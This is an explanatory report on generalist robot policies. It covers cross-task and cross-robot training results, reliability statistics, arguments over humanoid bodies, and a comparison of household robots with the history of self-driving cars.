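Another plausible explanation for that result is that the most varied recordings may also be the ones that most resemble unusual tasks like pressing a plunger. If so, the model lost relevant examples, and variety itself may have contributed less than it seems. A stricter experiment would remove varied recordings but keep any that resemble the test tasks. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that very large datasets are hard to divide cleanly. The experiment also included no specialist models, so it shows that variety helps a generalist, but not that the generalist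 beats a policy trained only for the plunger.

The evidence on new places also lacks a comparison with specialists. π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, and it did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, but those are also generalists. Nobody in these studies put a generalist and a single-task robot in the same unfamiliar home and timed how long each took to become useful.

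### When tasks and robots share one policy

A company that makes several robots can fine-tune a separate policy for each task, or pool all its data and train one policy for all of them. Two studies from 2026 compared these approaches and got different results.

In *RynnBrain 1.1*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on three long tasks, with 20 attempts at each. One robot had to sprinkle petals from a container and pour wine, and another, with human-like hands, had to pick up spatulas. A single policy trained jointly on many tasks and robots succeeded 91.67% of the time, compared with an average of 86.67% for separate policies.

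The joint policy succeeded 55 times out of 60 and the separate policies 52 times. The scores differed only on pouring wine, where the joint policy succeeded 19 times out of 20 and the separate policy 16. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so the experiment is better evidence that pooling did no serious harm than that it helped.

The same paper makes a more convincing comparison with Qwen, the general vision-language model on which Li and colleagues had built RynnBrain. They trained both models with the same recipe and demonstrations. The Qwen policies succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts and the RynnBrain policies in 52, a gap too large to blame on luck. RynnBrain's extra training had already covered things like locating objects in three dimensions and choosing where to grip them, so it made a much better specialist from the same number of demonstrations. This is another way in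 which broad training can make a new task easier to teach.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, found that pooling data from different robots can seriously harm a policy's performance. They used three robots: a humanoid upper body with two dexterous hands, a two-armed robot with a moving head and waist, and a single arm with a dexterous hand. They trained one specialist policy per robot, then one policy on the data from all three plus two simulated benchmarks. Each approach had 240 attempts, 20 at each of 12 real tasks.

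With ordinary training, average success fell from 60.8% for the specialists to 50.0% for the pooled policy. It fell by 10 or 15 percentage points on every one of the 12 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A movement that works for one robot's body can be wrong for another's, even when the cameras show similar scenes. The pooled policy may also have had less practice on each robot. Zhang and colleagues gave all their methods a budget of 60,000 training steps. If that budget applied to each policy, the pooled policy had to divide its steps among five sources, while each specialist could use all of its steps on one.

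### Giving some recordings more weight

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by changing how much each recording counts. Their method requires no human labels. It uses the camera image from shortly after each recorded movement, and works as follows:

1. A small network, the scorer, receives the situation before the movement and the movement itself.
2. It also receives a pool of possible outcomes. One is what actually happened next, and the others come from unrelated recordings.
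3. The scorer estimates how likely each outcome is to be the real one.
4. If it picks out the real outcome with confidence, the recording gets more weight in training. If the real outcome looks less likely than the average candidate, the recording gets less.

Suppose there are $N$ possible outcomes and the scorer gives the real one a probability of $p$. The score $T$ and the weight $w$ are then

$$T = \log(pN), \qquad w = \min\left(4,\ \max\left(\tfrac{1}{4},\ e^{T/\beta}\right)\right)$$

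where $\beta$ controls how strongly the score affects the weight. With 100 candidates, a scorer that is purely guessing gives each one a probability of 1%, so $T$ is 0 and the recording keeps its normal weight of 1. If the scorer gives the real outcome 5% and $\beta$ is 1.5, the weight rises to about 2.9. If it gives only 0.2%, the weight falls to about 0.34. The limits of ¼ and 4 stop a few recordings from dominating the training.

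The method relies on the idea that a skilled movement usually has a distinctive result, such as an open drawer, while a hesitant or fumbled one could leave the scene in almost any state. It can also give extra weight to recordings from another robot if the policy can interpret their results, so it keeps some of the benefit of pooling.

With this weighting, the pooled policy's success rate rose from 50.0% to 63.8%. The specialists also improved, from 60.8% to 67.1%, so the best specialists were still ahead of the best generalist. But the gap is only eight attempts out of 240 and could be due to chance. On the long tasks with several stages, the pooled policy did slightly better, at 65.0% against 63.3% for the better set of specialists.

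The weighting helped most when the data was bad. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the training data for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, by adding noise to movements, cutting recordings short and swapping instructions. The success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points with ordinary training and by 9.8 with weighting. A company that pools data from many customers should expect some of these faults. Together with π0.7's labels, the result suggests that a generalist's success depends a lot on how its makers sort the data, and that adding another robot's recordings without sorting them can make every robot perform worse.

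### Practising many tasks at once

The studies so far mostly trained policies on a fixed set of recordings. A deployed robot could also practise, and the case for a data flywheel is much stronger if practice at one job improves others. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, entirely in simulation.

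Korniak and colleagues started with the policy π0.5 and a benchmark called MolmoSpaces, in which a robot has to pick up household objects in different homes. Each task was one object in one scene, such as a fork in a particular kitchen. They trained the policy further on between 1 and 144 tasks, over ten rounds with 20 attempts at each task per round, so the largest experiment involved 28,800 attempts. They then tested it on familiar objects in new scenes and on six kinds of object absent from the training tasks.

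They compared three ways of learning from the attempts:

- Filtered fine-tuning keeps the successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is and trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well each possible movement will turn out. The policy proposes 32 short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest prediction.
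- Off-policy generative policy optimisation, or OGPO, also trains a critic, but then uses it to change the policy, so that the policy itself produces movements that the critic rates highly.

The critic estimates the quantity

$$Q(s,a,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t R_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the proposed movement and $c$ the task. $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $Q$ is the expected total reward if the robot makes this movement now and then follows its usual policy.

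The critic can learn before an attempt ends, because training pushes $Q(s,a,c)$ towards the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next situation. If closing the gripper round a handle usually leads to a successful lift, training raises the critic's estimate for a good grip, and then for the approach that led to it. The critic can also learn from failures, which filtered fine-tuning discards.

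When a policy practised several tasks, OGPO beat filtered fine-tuning on those tasks by 43 to 50 percentage points, and Best-of-N beat filtered fine-tuning by 15 to 21. Policies that practised only one task were slightly better at that task, on average, than those that practised many. However, with Best-of-N, learning 16 tasks separately took 2.9 times as many training steps as learning them together, for a similar improvement and with the same amount of data.

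### What carried over to unseen tasks

Practising a single task made the policy worse at picking up unseen objects. With practice on more tasks, the two methods that use a critic began to improve performance on objects and scenes outside the practice set. The largest gains over the original π0.5 were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points for new objects. The gains from filtered fine-tuning carried over much less to new objects and scenes.

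Variety of objects mattered more than variety of scenes. The policy hardly improved on new objects when it was trained with one object in up to 16 scenes, but it improved on both new objects and new scenes when it was trained with many objects, each in a single scene. A new kitchen mostly changes what the cameras see, while a new object may require a different grip.

Transfer also depended on how similar the objects were. Practice with spatulas seemed to help with forks and knives, which need a similar grip. Wine bottles were harder. After 144 tasks, Best-of-N succeeded with them 44% of the time, but OGPO managed only 12%, well below the original policy. OGPO was the best method on average, but its changes to the policy made the robot much better at handling objects like forks and worse at handling bottles.

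On LIBERO, a different simulated benchmark whose tasks have less in common, practice didn't improve performance on unseen tasks. The critic helped there only by reducing how much the policy forgot.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies for faster improvement after deployment, because it shows that robots can get better at things they did not practise. It still falls some way short of a working flywheel. All the MolmoSpaces tasks involved picking something up, and the simulator detected whether each attempt had succeeded and could reset the scene instantly. At a minute each, the 28,800 attempts would take 480 robot-hours in the real world. A fleet of 100 robots could supply those hours in a day, but somebody would still have to judge each result and put the object back.

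### How often they still fail

Benchmarks built by other groups give some idea of how well these policies perform in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues tested their policies on LIBERO and RoboCasa, and Korniak and colleagues report π0.5's starting performance on MolmoSpaces. All three benchmarks are simulated.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Specialist success | Generalist success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 40 manipulation tasks, 2,000 attempts | 97.8–98.3% | 96.2–97.4% |
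| RoboCasa | 24 kitchen tasks, 1,200 attempts | 54.2–55.6% | 50.8–55.0% |
| MolmoSpaces | Selected picking tasks | Not reported as a single figure | About 30% for π0.5 before practice |

(The ranges cover ordinary and weighted training.) LIBERO is now too easy to show differences between good policies. RoboCasa is more revealing. Even the better specialist managed only 38.3% on picking things up and putting them elsewhere, which makes up most of tidying a house. Korniak and colleagues chose MolmoSpaces tasks that π0.5 could sometimes do but often failed, so their figure is not an overall score for the benchmark. Toyota's researchers also deliberately made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so that differences between policies would be easier to see.

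A policy can beat all its rivals and still fail far too often to work unsupervised. On Alibaba's three tasks, π0.5 succeeded 65% of the time and the joint RynnBrain policy 91.67%, which removes about three quarters of the failures. But a robot that did 20 such jobs a day would still fail at one or two of them. π0.7 succeeds 60–80% of the time on tasks it has not seen, so a robot using it for 20 such tasks a day would fail at between four and eight.

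Long jobs make this worse because errors accumulate. A robot with a 98% chance of completing each step will finish a ten-step job only about 82% of the time if every step has to go right. It can do better if it notices mistakes and tries again, but then noticing mistakes matters as much as the success rate of each step.

Small tests also can't establish high reliability. If a robot succeeds in all of 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, showing that the failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ attempts without a failure. To show that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a company would need around 3,000 successes in a row on that one task, in conditions like those in the customer's home. None of the real-robot comparisons above has anything like that many attempts per task.

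The scores also don't reflect how serious a failure is. For several of π0.7's tasks, Ai and colleagues give points for partial progress. Slicing a zucchini earns one point for picking up the knife correctly, one for cutting the whole zucchini into thin, even slices, and one for returning the knife safely to its place. A robot that slices perfectly and then drops the knife on the floor gets two points, the same as a robot that puts the knife away but leaves the slices uneven. That may be good enough for a researcher comparing two policies, but a parent with a toddler in the kitchen would consider the dropped knife much worse.

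Finally, people supervise these tests closely. They set up the objects, start the robot and decide when a real-world attempt is over. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer with no further help, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better with the spoken coaching described earlier, and roughly as well by itself once they had trained its high-level policy on that coaching. An unsupervised robot in a new home would have to recognise that it was stuck and then find another way or ask for help, and success rates measured under close supervision provide little evidence of whether it would.

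## Will robots converge on one body, or only on shared software?

Some people in the industry expect almost all general-purpose robots to be humanoids. Others expect one kind of model to run many different bodies, and still others expect single-task robots to keep most markets. These predictions overlap, because humanoids, vacuums and laundry folders could all run on shared software. The best evidence for choosing between them comes from cross-embodiment transfer, the use of skills learned on one body in another. If skills transfer easily, makers have little reason to settle on a single shape. Otherwise, the body with the most data will improve faster than the rest, and other makers may have to copy it.

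### Who expects what

Elon Musk, the best-known advocate of humanoids, has predicted that Tesla's Optimus could become the biggest product ever made, with public sales possible by the end of 2027, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October report in MIT Technology Review. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers, said in January that humanoids would match human ability this year. That looks very unlikely, given the failure rates in the previous section and the less than a month that remains. Many researchers make the much safer prediction that humanoids "or some other kind of physical embodiment of AI" will become normal, according to Modar Alaoui, a venture capitalist who founded an industry conference called the Humanoids Summit (Fortune, 2025).

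Some companies that build humanoids are more cautious about homes. Boston Dynamics, owned by the carmaker Hyundai, is preparing to manufacture humanoids on a large scale for industrial work (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). But its chief strategy officer, Marc Theermann, doubted in an interview excerpted by Longreads (2025) that humanoids in the home are "a thing in the foreseeable future". Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move bins for customers, estimates that robots are another 10 years from doing useful work in homes. Both men would gain from a large home market, so their doubts deserve more weight than a competitor's would.

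Levine expects many bodies, each a "minimal package" with only the hardware its work requires. A laundry robot might be two arms fixed to a table, and a kitchen robot might also have wheels. Physical Intelligence sells models, so it benefits if its customers can use whatever body they like.

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, comes closest to defending machines built for particular jobs. He called the idea of humanoid assistants learning to do people's work within decades "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). Brooks has commercial interests of his own, since he co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum, and is chief technology officer of a company that makes robots for factories and warehouses (Jewish World Review). But he has more experience with humanoids than most of their advocates.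 His MIT group started building one in 1992, and Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008, sold thousands of humanoids.

### What a human shape is good for

Builders design homes for people, so a robot with a human's height, reach and hands should be able to use the same shelves, handles and stairs. This is a good reason to give a robot arms that reach a worktop and a gripper that can hold a drawer handle, but a weaker reason to give it legs. Physical Intelligence's mobile robots move on wheels, and a wheeled base is enough for a flat on one level. Legs are much more useful in a house with stairs or with toys all over the floor.

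A human-like body might also make better use of recordings of people. A computer can translate the movements of a person's hand fairly directly to a five-fingered robot hand, whereas a two-fingered gripper has to do the job some other way. The experiment in which a humanoid did worse in simulation after its developers removed some of the human data supports part of this argument. However, Generalist's robots also benefited from recordings of people, even though the robots' grippers are quite unlike human hands. Robots can therefore learn from these recordings without a human-like body, although a humanoid may learn more from each hour of recording.

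Advocates also argue that if one design can do most jobs, a factory can build millions of copies and spread its costs over all of them. Chinese makers produced over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to official figures in 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026). (That exceeds the worldwide shipments Counterpoint counted over nine months, so the official figures may include unsold robots or a wider range of machines.) But a humanoid needs motors for legs and fingers that a laundry robot could do without. Makers of different bodies can also buy the same motors and cameras, and so get some of the savings from volume without agreeing on a shape. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) describes the relatively high cost of Agility's robots as a hurdle to widespread use.

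Humanoid bodies have improved. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, three robots ran 100 metres in less than Usain Bolt's world record time of 9.58 seconds (Novak, 2026, *The Best Robot Fails From the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*). Other robots couldn't stop shaking, and at least one hit an obstacle and caught fire.

Running is a poor guide to housework, though. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is relatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". But a shirt changes shape when a robot touches it, and a glass may slip. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman says the robot's "brain" is harder to create than its body. If he is right, a better humanoid body won't solve the main problem.

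### Brooks on hands and falls

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes two main arguments against the current generation of humanoids. First, companies hope to teach them dexterity from videos of people's hands, but a video doesn't record what the hands felt. (A later section covers touch sensing.) Second, a full-size walking robot is dangerous to stand near, because it has to keep shifting its weight to stay upright and may fall on someone if it fails. He advises people to keep three metres away.

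His argument about dexterity is a reason to doubt that a humanoid will soon do everything a person's hands can do. It doesn't really count against the human shape, because a two-fingered gripper that learns from video lacks the same information about touch. A robot can also be useful without human dexterity. Generalist's robots folded boxes and packed phones at a 99% average success rate.

The argument about falling does concern the body, and simple physics supports it. A robot that topples releases energy

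$$E = mg\,\Delta h$$

where $m$ is its mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and $\Delta h$ is how far its centre of mass drops. Take a robot of 60 kg whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. It releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight falling 4.8 metres. If a maker halves the robot in every dimension, its mass falls to an eighth and the drop to a half, so it releases only a sixteenth of the energy. But a robot that small can't reach the worktop, and reaching the worktop was one of the main reasons to copy the human shape in the first place.

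A low, heavy wheeled base avoids most of this risk because it stays upright when the power fails. Brooks expects successful robots to move in this direction. He predicts that in 15 years people will still call robots "humanoid" when they have wheels, varying numbers of arms and hands unlike ours.

### Folding shirts on unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could do a task on one robot when all the recordings of that task came from other robots. In the hardest cases, the recordings came from a small, light two-armed robot, and the test used the UR5e, a much longer and heavier industrial arm.

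| Task | Robots in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small, two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack; organising Tupperware | UR5e, two arms | Small, two arms | π0.5 did much worse; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting a shirt in a bag | Small, two arms | UR5e, one arm | π0.7 did far better than the older models |
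| Folding towels and shirts | Small, two arms | UR5e, two arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with generated pictures of each step |

The older models worked adequately when the robots' bodies were similar, but fell behind as the differences grew. This suggests that better models can transfer skills between bodies that are less alike.

π0.7 didn't simply copy the recorded movements. On the small robot, the operators often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the shirt from directly above, which suits the position of the larger arms. For the bagging task, the small robot needed one arm to hold the bag open and another to put the shirt in, but π0.7 found a way to do the job with a single UR5e arm.

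Ai and colleagues then compared π0.7 with 10 people teleoperating the same UR5e arms. These people were in the top 2% of the company's operators by experience, averaging about 375 hours across all its robots. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice, under the same time limit and scoring rules as π0.7.

The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and scored 90.9% for partial progress, while π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and scored 85.6%. Thirty attempts are too few to establish a close match, because 24 successes could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 61% to 92%. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the researchers must have counted or averaged the attempts in some other way.

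The operators were also making their first attempts with an awkward machine, and would presumably improve after an afternoon of practice. Ai and colleagues didn't train a specialist on shirts folded by the UR5e, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance the company lost by relying on transfer. It does show that a customer could get a useful starting level of performance without paying anyone to record demonstrations on the new arms. The robot could then practise and record its own attempts.

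This is better evidence of generalisation than the air fryer experiment, because checking which robot made each recording is much easier than searching the training data for every similar appliance. Physical Intelligence later found small amounts of relevant training data that may explain π0.7's partial success with the air fryer, according to *Media Monitor*.

The experiment still has two limits. First, π0.7 had already learned other tasks from recordings of the UR5e, so only the combination of that robot and laundry was new. A company that invents an unusual body therefore can't assume that π0.7 will control it straight away. Second, all the robots in the experiment had two-fingered grippers. Transfer between two kinds of arm supports Levine's expectation that robots will have many kinds of body, but it is weak evidence that the same model could control a humanoid with legs and five-fingered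 hands.

### What makes transfer fail

The simplest problem is reach. Consider an arm that moves in a flat plane and has two segments of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$. If the angles at its shoulder and elbow are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the horizontal position of its gripper is

$$x = l_1\cos q_1 + l_2\cos(q_1+q_2)$$

If both segments of a robot's arm are 50% longer, the same joint angles put the gripper 50% further from the shoulder. A policy that has memorised joint angles for picking up a cup will therefore reach past the cup.

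One way to adapt a policy to a new arm is end-effector control, in which the policy specifies where the gripper should go and a conventional program works out the joint angles. Ai and colleagues tried this with π0.5 and π0.6 and found no substantial advantage over commanding the joints directly. Correcting for the arm's geometry evidently isn't enough. The new arm may reach the right point but hit the table with its elbow, or be unable to tilt the gripper as the original robot did. It then needs a different way of doing the job.

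Grippers create a similar problem. A two-fingered gripper opens and closes, while a human-like hand has many joints that have to move together. *Being-H0.5* (2026), by the BeingBeyond team, explains that a policy trained mainly on simple grippers can drift into unstable movements when controlling such a hand. Combining recordings from both can make the problem worse, because the same numbers may produce quite different movements. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' pooled policy did worse than their specialists.

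Robots also follow commands at different rates. The UR5e takes 20 commands a second and Physical Intelligence's other robots take 50. π0.7 produces 50 commands at a time, which cover one second on the faster robots and two and a half seconds on the UR5e. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before moving on to a newer set. That takes at most half a second on the faster robots but 0.75 or 1.25 seconds on the UR5e, so the UR5e may react later if a sleeve slips.

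Finally, two arms can respond differently to the same command. π0.7 sends target positions to a simple controller, which decides how hard each motor should push. A standard version uses the rule

$$\tau = K_p(q^*-q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $\tau$ is the turning force, $q^*$ the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot q$ the speed of the joint. The first term pushes the joint towards the target, and the second slows it down. With the same settings $K_p$ and $K_d$, a heavy arm takes longer to start moving and is more likely to overshoot. Engineers can adjust the settings for each robot, but the new arm still won't move exactly as the old one did.

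### One model for hands, arms and humanoids

The BeingBeyond team tried to solve these problems for a wider range of bodies. It trained Being-H0.5 on 35,000 hours of data, including 16,000 hours of video of people and 14,000 hours from 30 kinds of robot. It then controlled five real robots with a single trained model, including a Unitree G1 humanoid, an ordinary arm with a human-like hand, and a small low-cost arm.

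The model represents every movement as a list of numbers in which each place has a fixed meaning. For example, the position of a wrist can occupy the same place whether the wrist is a person's or a robot's. Some parts of the network learn movements common to all the bodies, and others specialise in particular bodies. The training also prepares the model for different control rates and delays.

On the real robots, the specialist versions were still the strongest. The generalist came close, but only after the broad pretraining. It also had some success on combinations of task and robot for which it had no data, but the success rate was low, and the team describes it only as "non-zero". That is far below π0.7's 80% with shirts, though the bodies also differed far more. Together, the two results suggest that transfer already works quite well between arms with similar grippers, and much less well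 between grippers and hands.

A study of whole-body control addressed the narrower problem of keeping humanoids of different designs balanced and moving with one generalist controller. The generalist reached about 85% of the specialist controllers' return, the total reward a policy collects during an attempt. A robot can lose reward by moving clumsily without falling over, so this figure is not a success rate. When the researchers fine-tuned the generalist for a particular humanoid, it beat the specialists by about 10%.

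Toyota found the same pattern with tasks, where broad training was most useful as a starting point for specialist models. The pattern means a company that makes humanoids doesn't have to teach each new design to walk from scratch. If it also holds for other bodies, their makers could start from a shared model and spend a modest amount on fine-tuning, which would remove one of the best reasons for everybody to build the same robot.

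### The chatbot companies arrive

Until recently, companies that specialised in robots built most robot foundation models, with Google as the main exception. In 2026 several developers of general-purpose AI entered the field. *梁文锋、闫俊杰、杨植麟，集体盯上机器人* (易, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved higher success rates in simulation than models built specifically for robots. Neither company designed its model around a particular robot, so the result supports the case for shared software.

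Google DeepMind has gone furthest with real machines. InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026) reports that the company launched Gemini Robotics in March 2025, updated it last month and has tested it on humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines. There the latest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, picked up items and packed them into boxes with a 96% success rate, according to 易. Gemini Robotics also runs on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, so the same family of models already controls quite different bodies. But a 96% success rate still means one failure in 25, and a production line is far more predictable than a kitchen.

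MIT Technology Review's report was more pessimistic, describing even the most advanced systems, including Gemini Robotics, as highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. In it, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that methods that work for language don't work for robotics, and Hurst called the idea that more data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. "Highly likely to fail" is too strong for π0.7, which succeeds more often than not on unseen tasks. But the report is right that performance drops outside the training data, and so far no general AI model has shown comparable results across many real bodies.

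General models are currently better suited to planning than to moving. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October that GPT-6 had led to breakthroughs in task planning and navigation. Instructions such as "open the fridge" are the same for every robot, so planning is fairly easy to share. Commands for moving an arm depend on the robot's body and have to come quickly. A robot that takes 50 commands a second would be 100 commands behind if a large general model needed two seconds to respond. π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to produce its next set of commands, and its training allows for delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

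易 also lists real-time control, delicate handling and cost as limits of general models, but reports that these models are starting to take over fast control of movement as well. This shift would be most dangerous for start-ups that have only data and a model. A company with its own robots, customers and test sites would still have something that AI developers need.

AI developers seem to agree, since several are investing in robot bodies. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, bought about 141 million yuan (roughly $20 million) of Unitree shares in August and can't sell them for three years. According to Unitree's share-offering documents, Unitree will give DeepSeek priority over other model developers when their terms are equal. DeepSeek has also reportedly invested in two robotics start-ups, and OpenAI is building its own humanoid. MiniMax, a Chinese rival, is also hiring people to work on robot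 models, but it still does this research mainly in digital environments.

According to 凤凰网, robot makers mostly concentrate on keeping their own machines running reliably, and the industry hopes that AI companies will supply one model that fits them all. That is more likely now that general AI developers are entering the field, because they can spread the cost of a model over far more customers than a robot maker can. But their investments may limit how widely they share it. DeepSeek has a reason to make its models work best on Unitree's robots, and OpenAI will have a reason to favour its own humanoid. Updates for a laundry robot with unusual arms could then be delayed, even if the model can control it.

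## Is a home an easier place to learn than a road?

People who doubt that household robots will arrive soon often point to self-driving cars. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Patel told Levine that he remembered watching videos of a self-driving car going to Taco Bell when he was a teenager, and that such cars had only now reached the public. He suggested that if a robot gives an impressive demonstration of running a house in 2030, it might take another ten years to become a dependable product.

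Levine doesn't dispute the history, but he thinks robots can learn in ways that cars can't. A robot can make many mistakes in a kitchen, correct them and still finish the job.

### How long the cars took

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, announced in February 2023 that its cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*) and were above 400,000 in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By September it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, although its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record,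 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

By the end of June the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The first million took about 14 years from the start of the project, and the next 270 million took less than three and a half. If household robots follow the same pattern, people may wait a long time for the first good one and then see them spread quickly. Even rapid growth is hard to forecast, though. eWeek expected Waymo to reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but it managed less than half that.

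According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes against an expected 58, and about 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024. The expected numbers come from police records for the same cities, leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the expected injury crashes upwards, because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number is about 696, still nearly four times Waymo's total.

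David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune, wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. He may be right about minor bumps, which people often don't report, but the gap in injuries is too wide for differences in reporting to explain. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and this limit matters more for the comparison with homes.

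Tesla started carrying passengers much later and with newer AI, so its record gives some idea of how much a late start helps. Its Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Musk said that summer that half the US population would have access by the end of the year (The Standard, *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, 2026). But Tesla did not carry passengers without a monitor until January 2026, according to Notebookcheck. It launched driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April (Tesla, *TSLA Q1 2026 Update*, 2026), and Tesla (2026) reports that the service opened in three Florida cities in July.

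Since then Tesla has also grown quickly. It passed a million driverless miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In its best week up to late October it drove 558,000, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On 2 December Tesla announced that it had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari couldn't establish whether that includes supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

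Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million miles up to 18 October, according to a short summary on the Chinese news site DoNews. Tesla reports no injuries over that distance and estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes. This is encouraging, but it's too little driving to compare with Waymo. At 95% confidence, Tesla's true rate could still be as high as nearly one injury crash per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67.

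Tesla's Cybercab, a two-door car without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The four crashes in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage. There are probably still too few crashes to establish a trend.

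### Levine's reply

Levine began with perception, the software that works out what the cameras are showing. In 2009, he told Patel, engineers could build a system that gave a very good demonstration, but they "hit a brick wall" when they tried to make it work more widely. Perception now copes far better with unfamiliar surroundings. He said this progress makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009 but doesn't make robotics easier than driving.

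Tesla's experience partly supports him, since the company went from supervised to driverless rides in about seven months. But by then it had been working on driver-assistance software for roughly a decade, and Musk's forecast was still badly wrong. Better perception evidently shortens the wait, but the length of the wait is still hard to predict.

Levine's most important argument is that mistakes in the home are often easier to recover from and learn from than mistakes on the road. Nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many parents would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, even though dishes break. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, which finishes the job and produces a record of the mistake and the remedy. That record can help the robot avoid dropping the next sock.

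People nearby can also help a robot learn. Someone who wants the laundry done has a good reason to tell the robot what it got wrong, and Levine's team has already improved robots by giving them spoken instructions. Levine expects a robot and a person to do better together than either would alone, with the person's hints and corrections serving as training data.

Some mistakes are too serious for a robot to learn from by making them, and Levine relies on common sense to prevent those. In 2019 he said that robots would have to teach themselves common sense before they could live in people's homes, and that it was hard to predict when they would (MIT Technology Review, *Robots won't make it into our houses until they get common sense*). By 2025 he thought that language models could supply much of it. For example, a model can give a sensible answer about what might happen to a person who walks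 across a floor with a "slippery" sign on it, without needing any physical experience of slipping.

However, answering a question about a hazard is easier than noticing the hazard. A robot busy with a saucepan has to notice, without being asked, that a tea towel is too close to the hob. It has to pick the towel out from everything else in view before the towel catches fire.

Levine told Patel that manipulation is in some ways "a much, much harder problem" than driving, and he doesn't claim that housework is easier overall. A robot with two arms has to coordinate a dozen or more joints while handling things that bend, slip and spill, whereas a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, largely to avoid touching anything. He thinks homes are attractive because a company can begin with a small job and expand from there.

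The contrast with driving is less sharp than the example of the child and the dishes suggests. Robotaxis also had instructors, their safety monitors, and many road mishaps are minor. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reports, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But a car maker can't limit its cars to small mistakes, because a car that misjudges a gap may scrape a bumper at walking pace or kill a cyclist at 40 mph.

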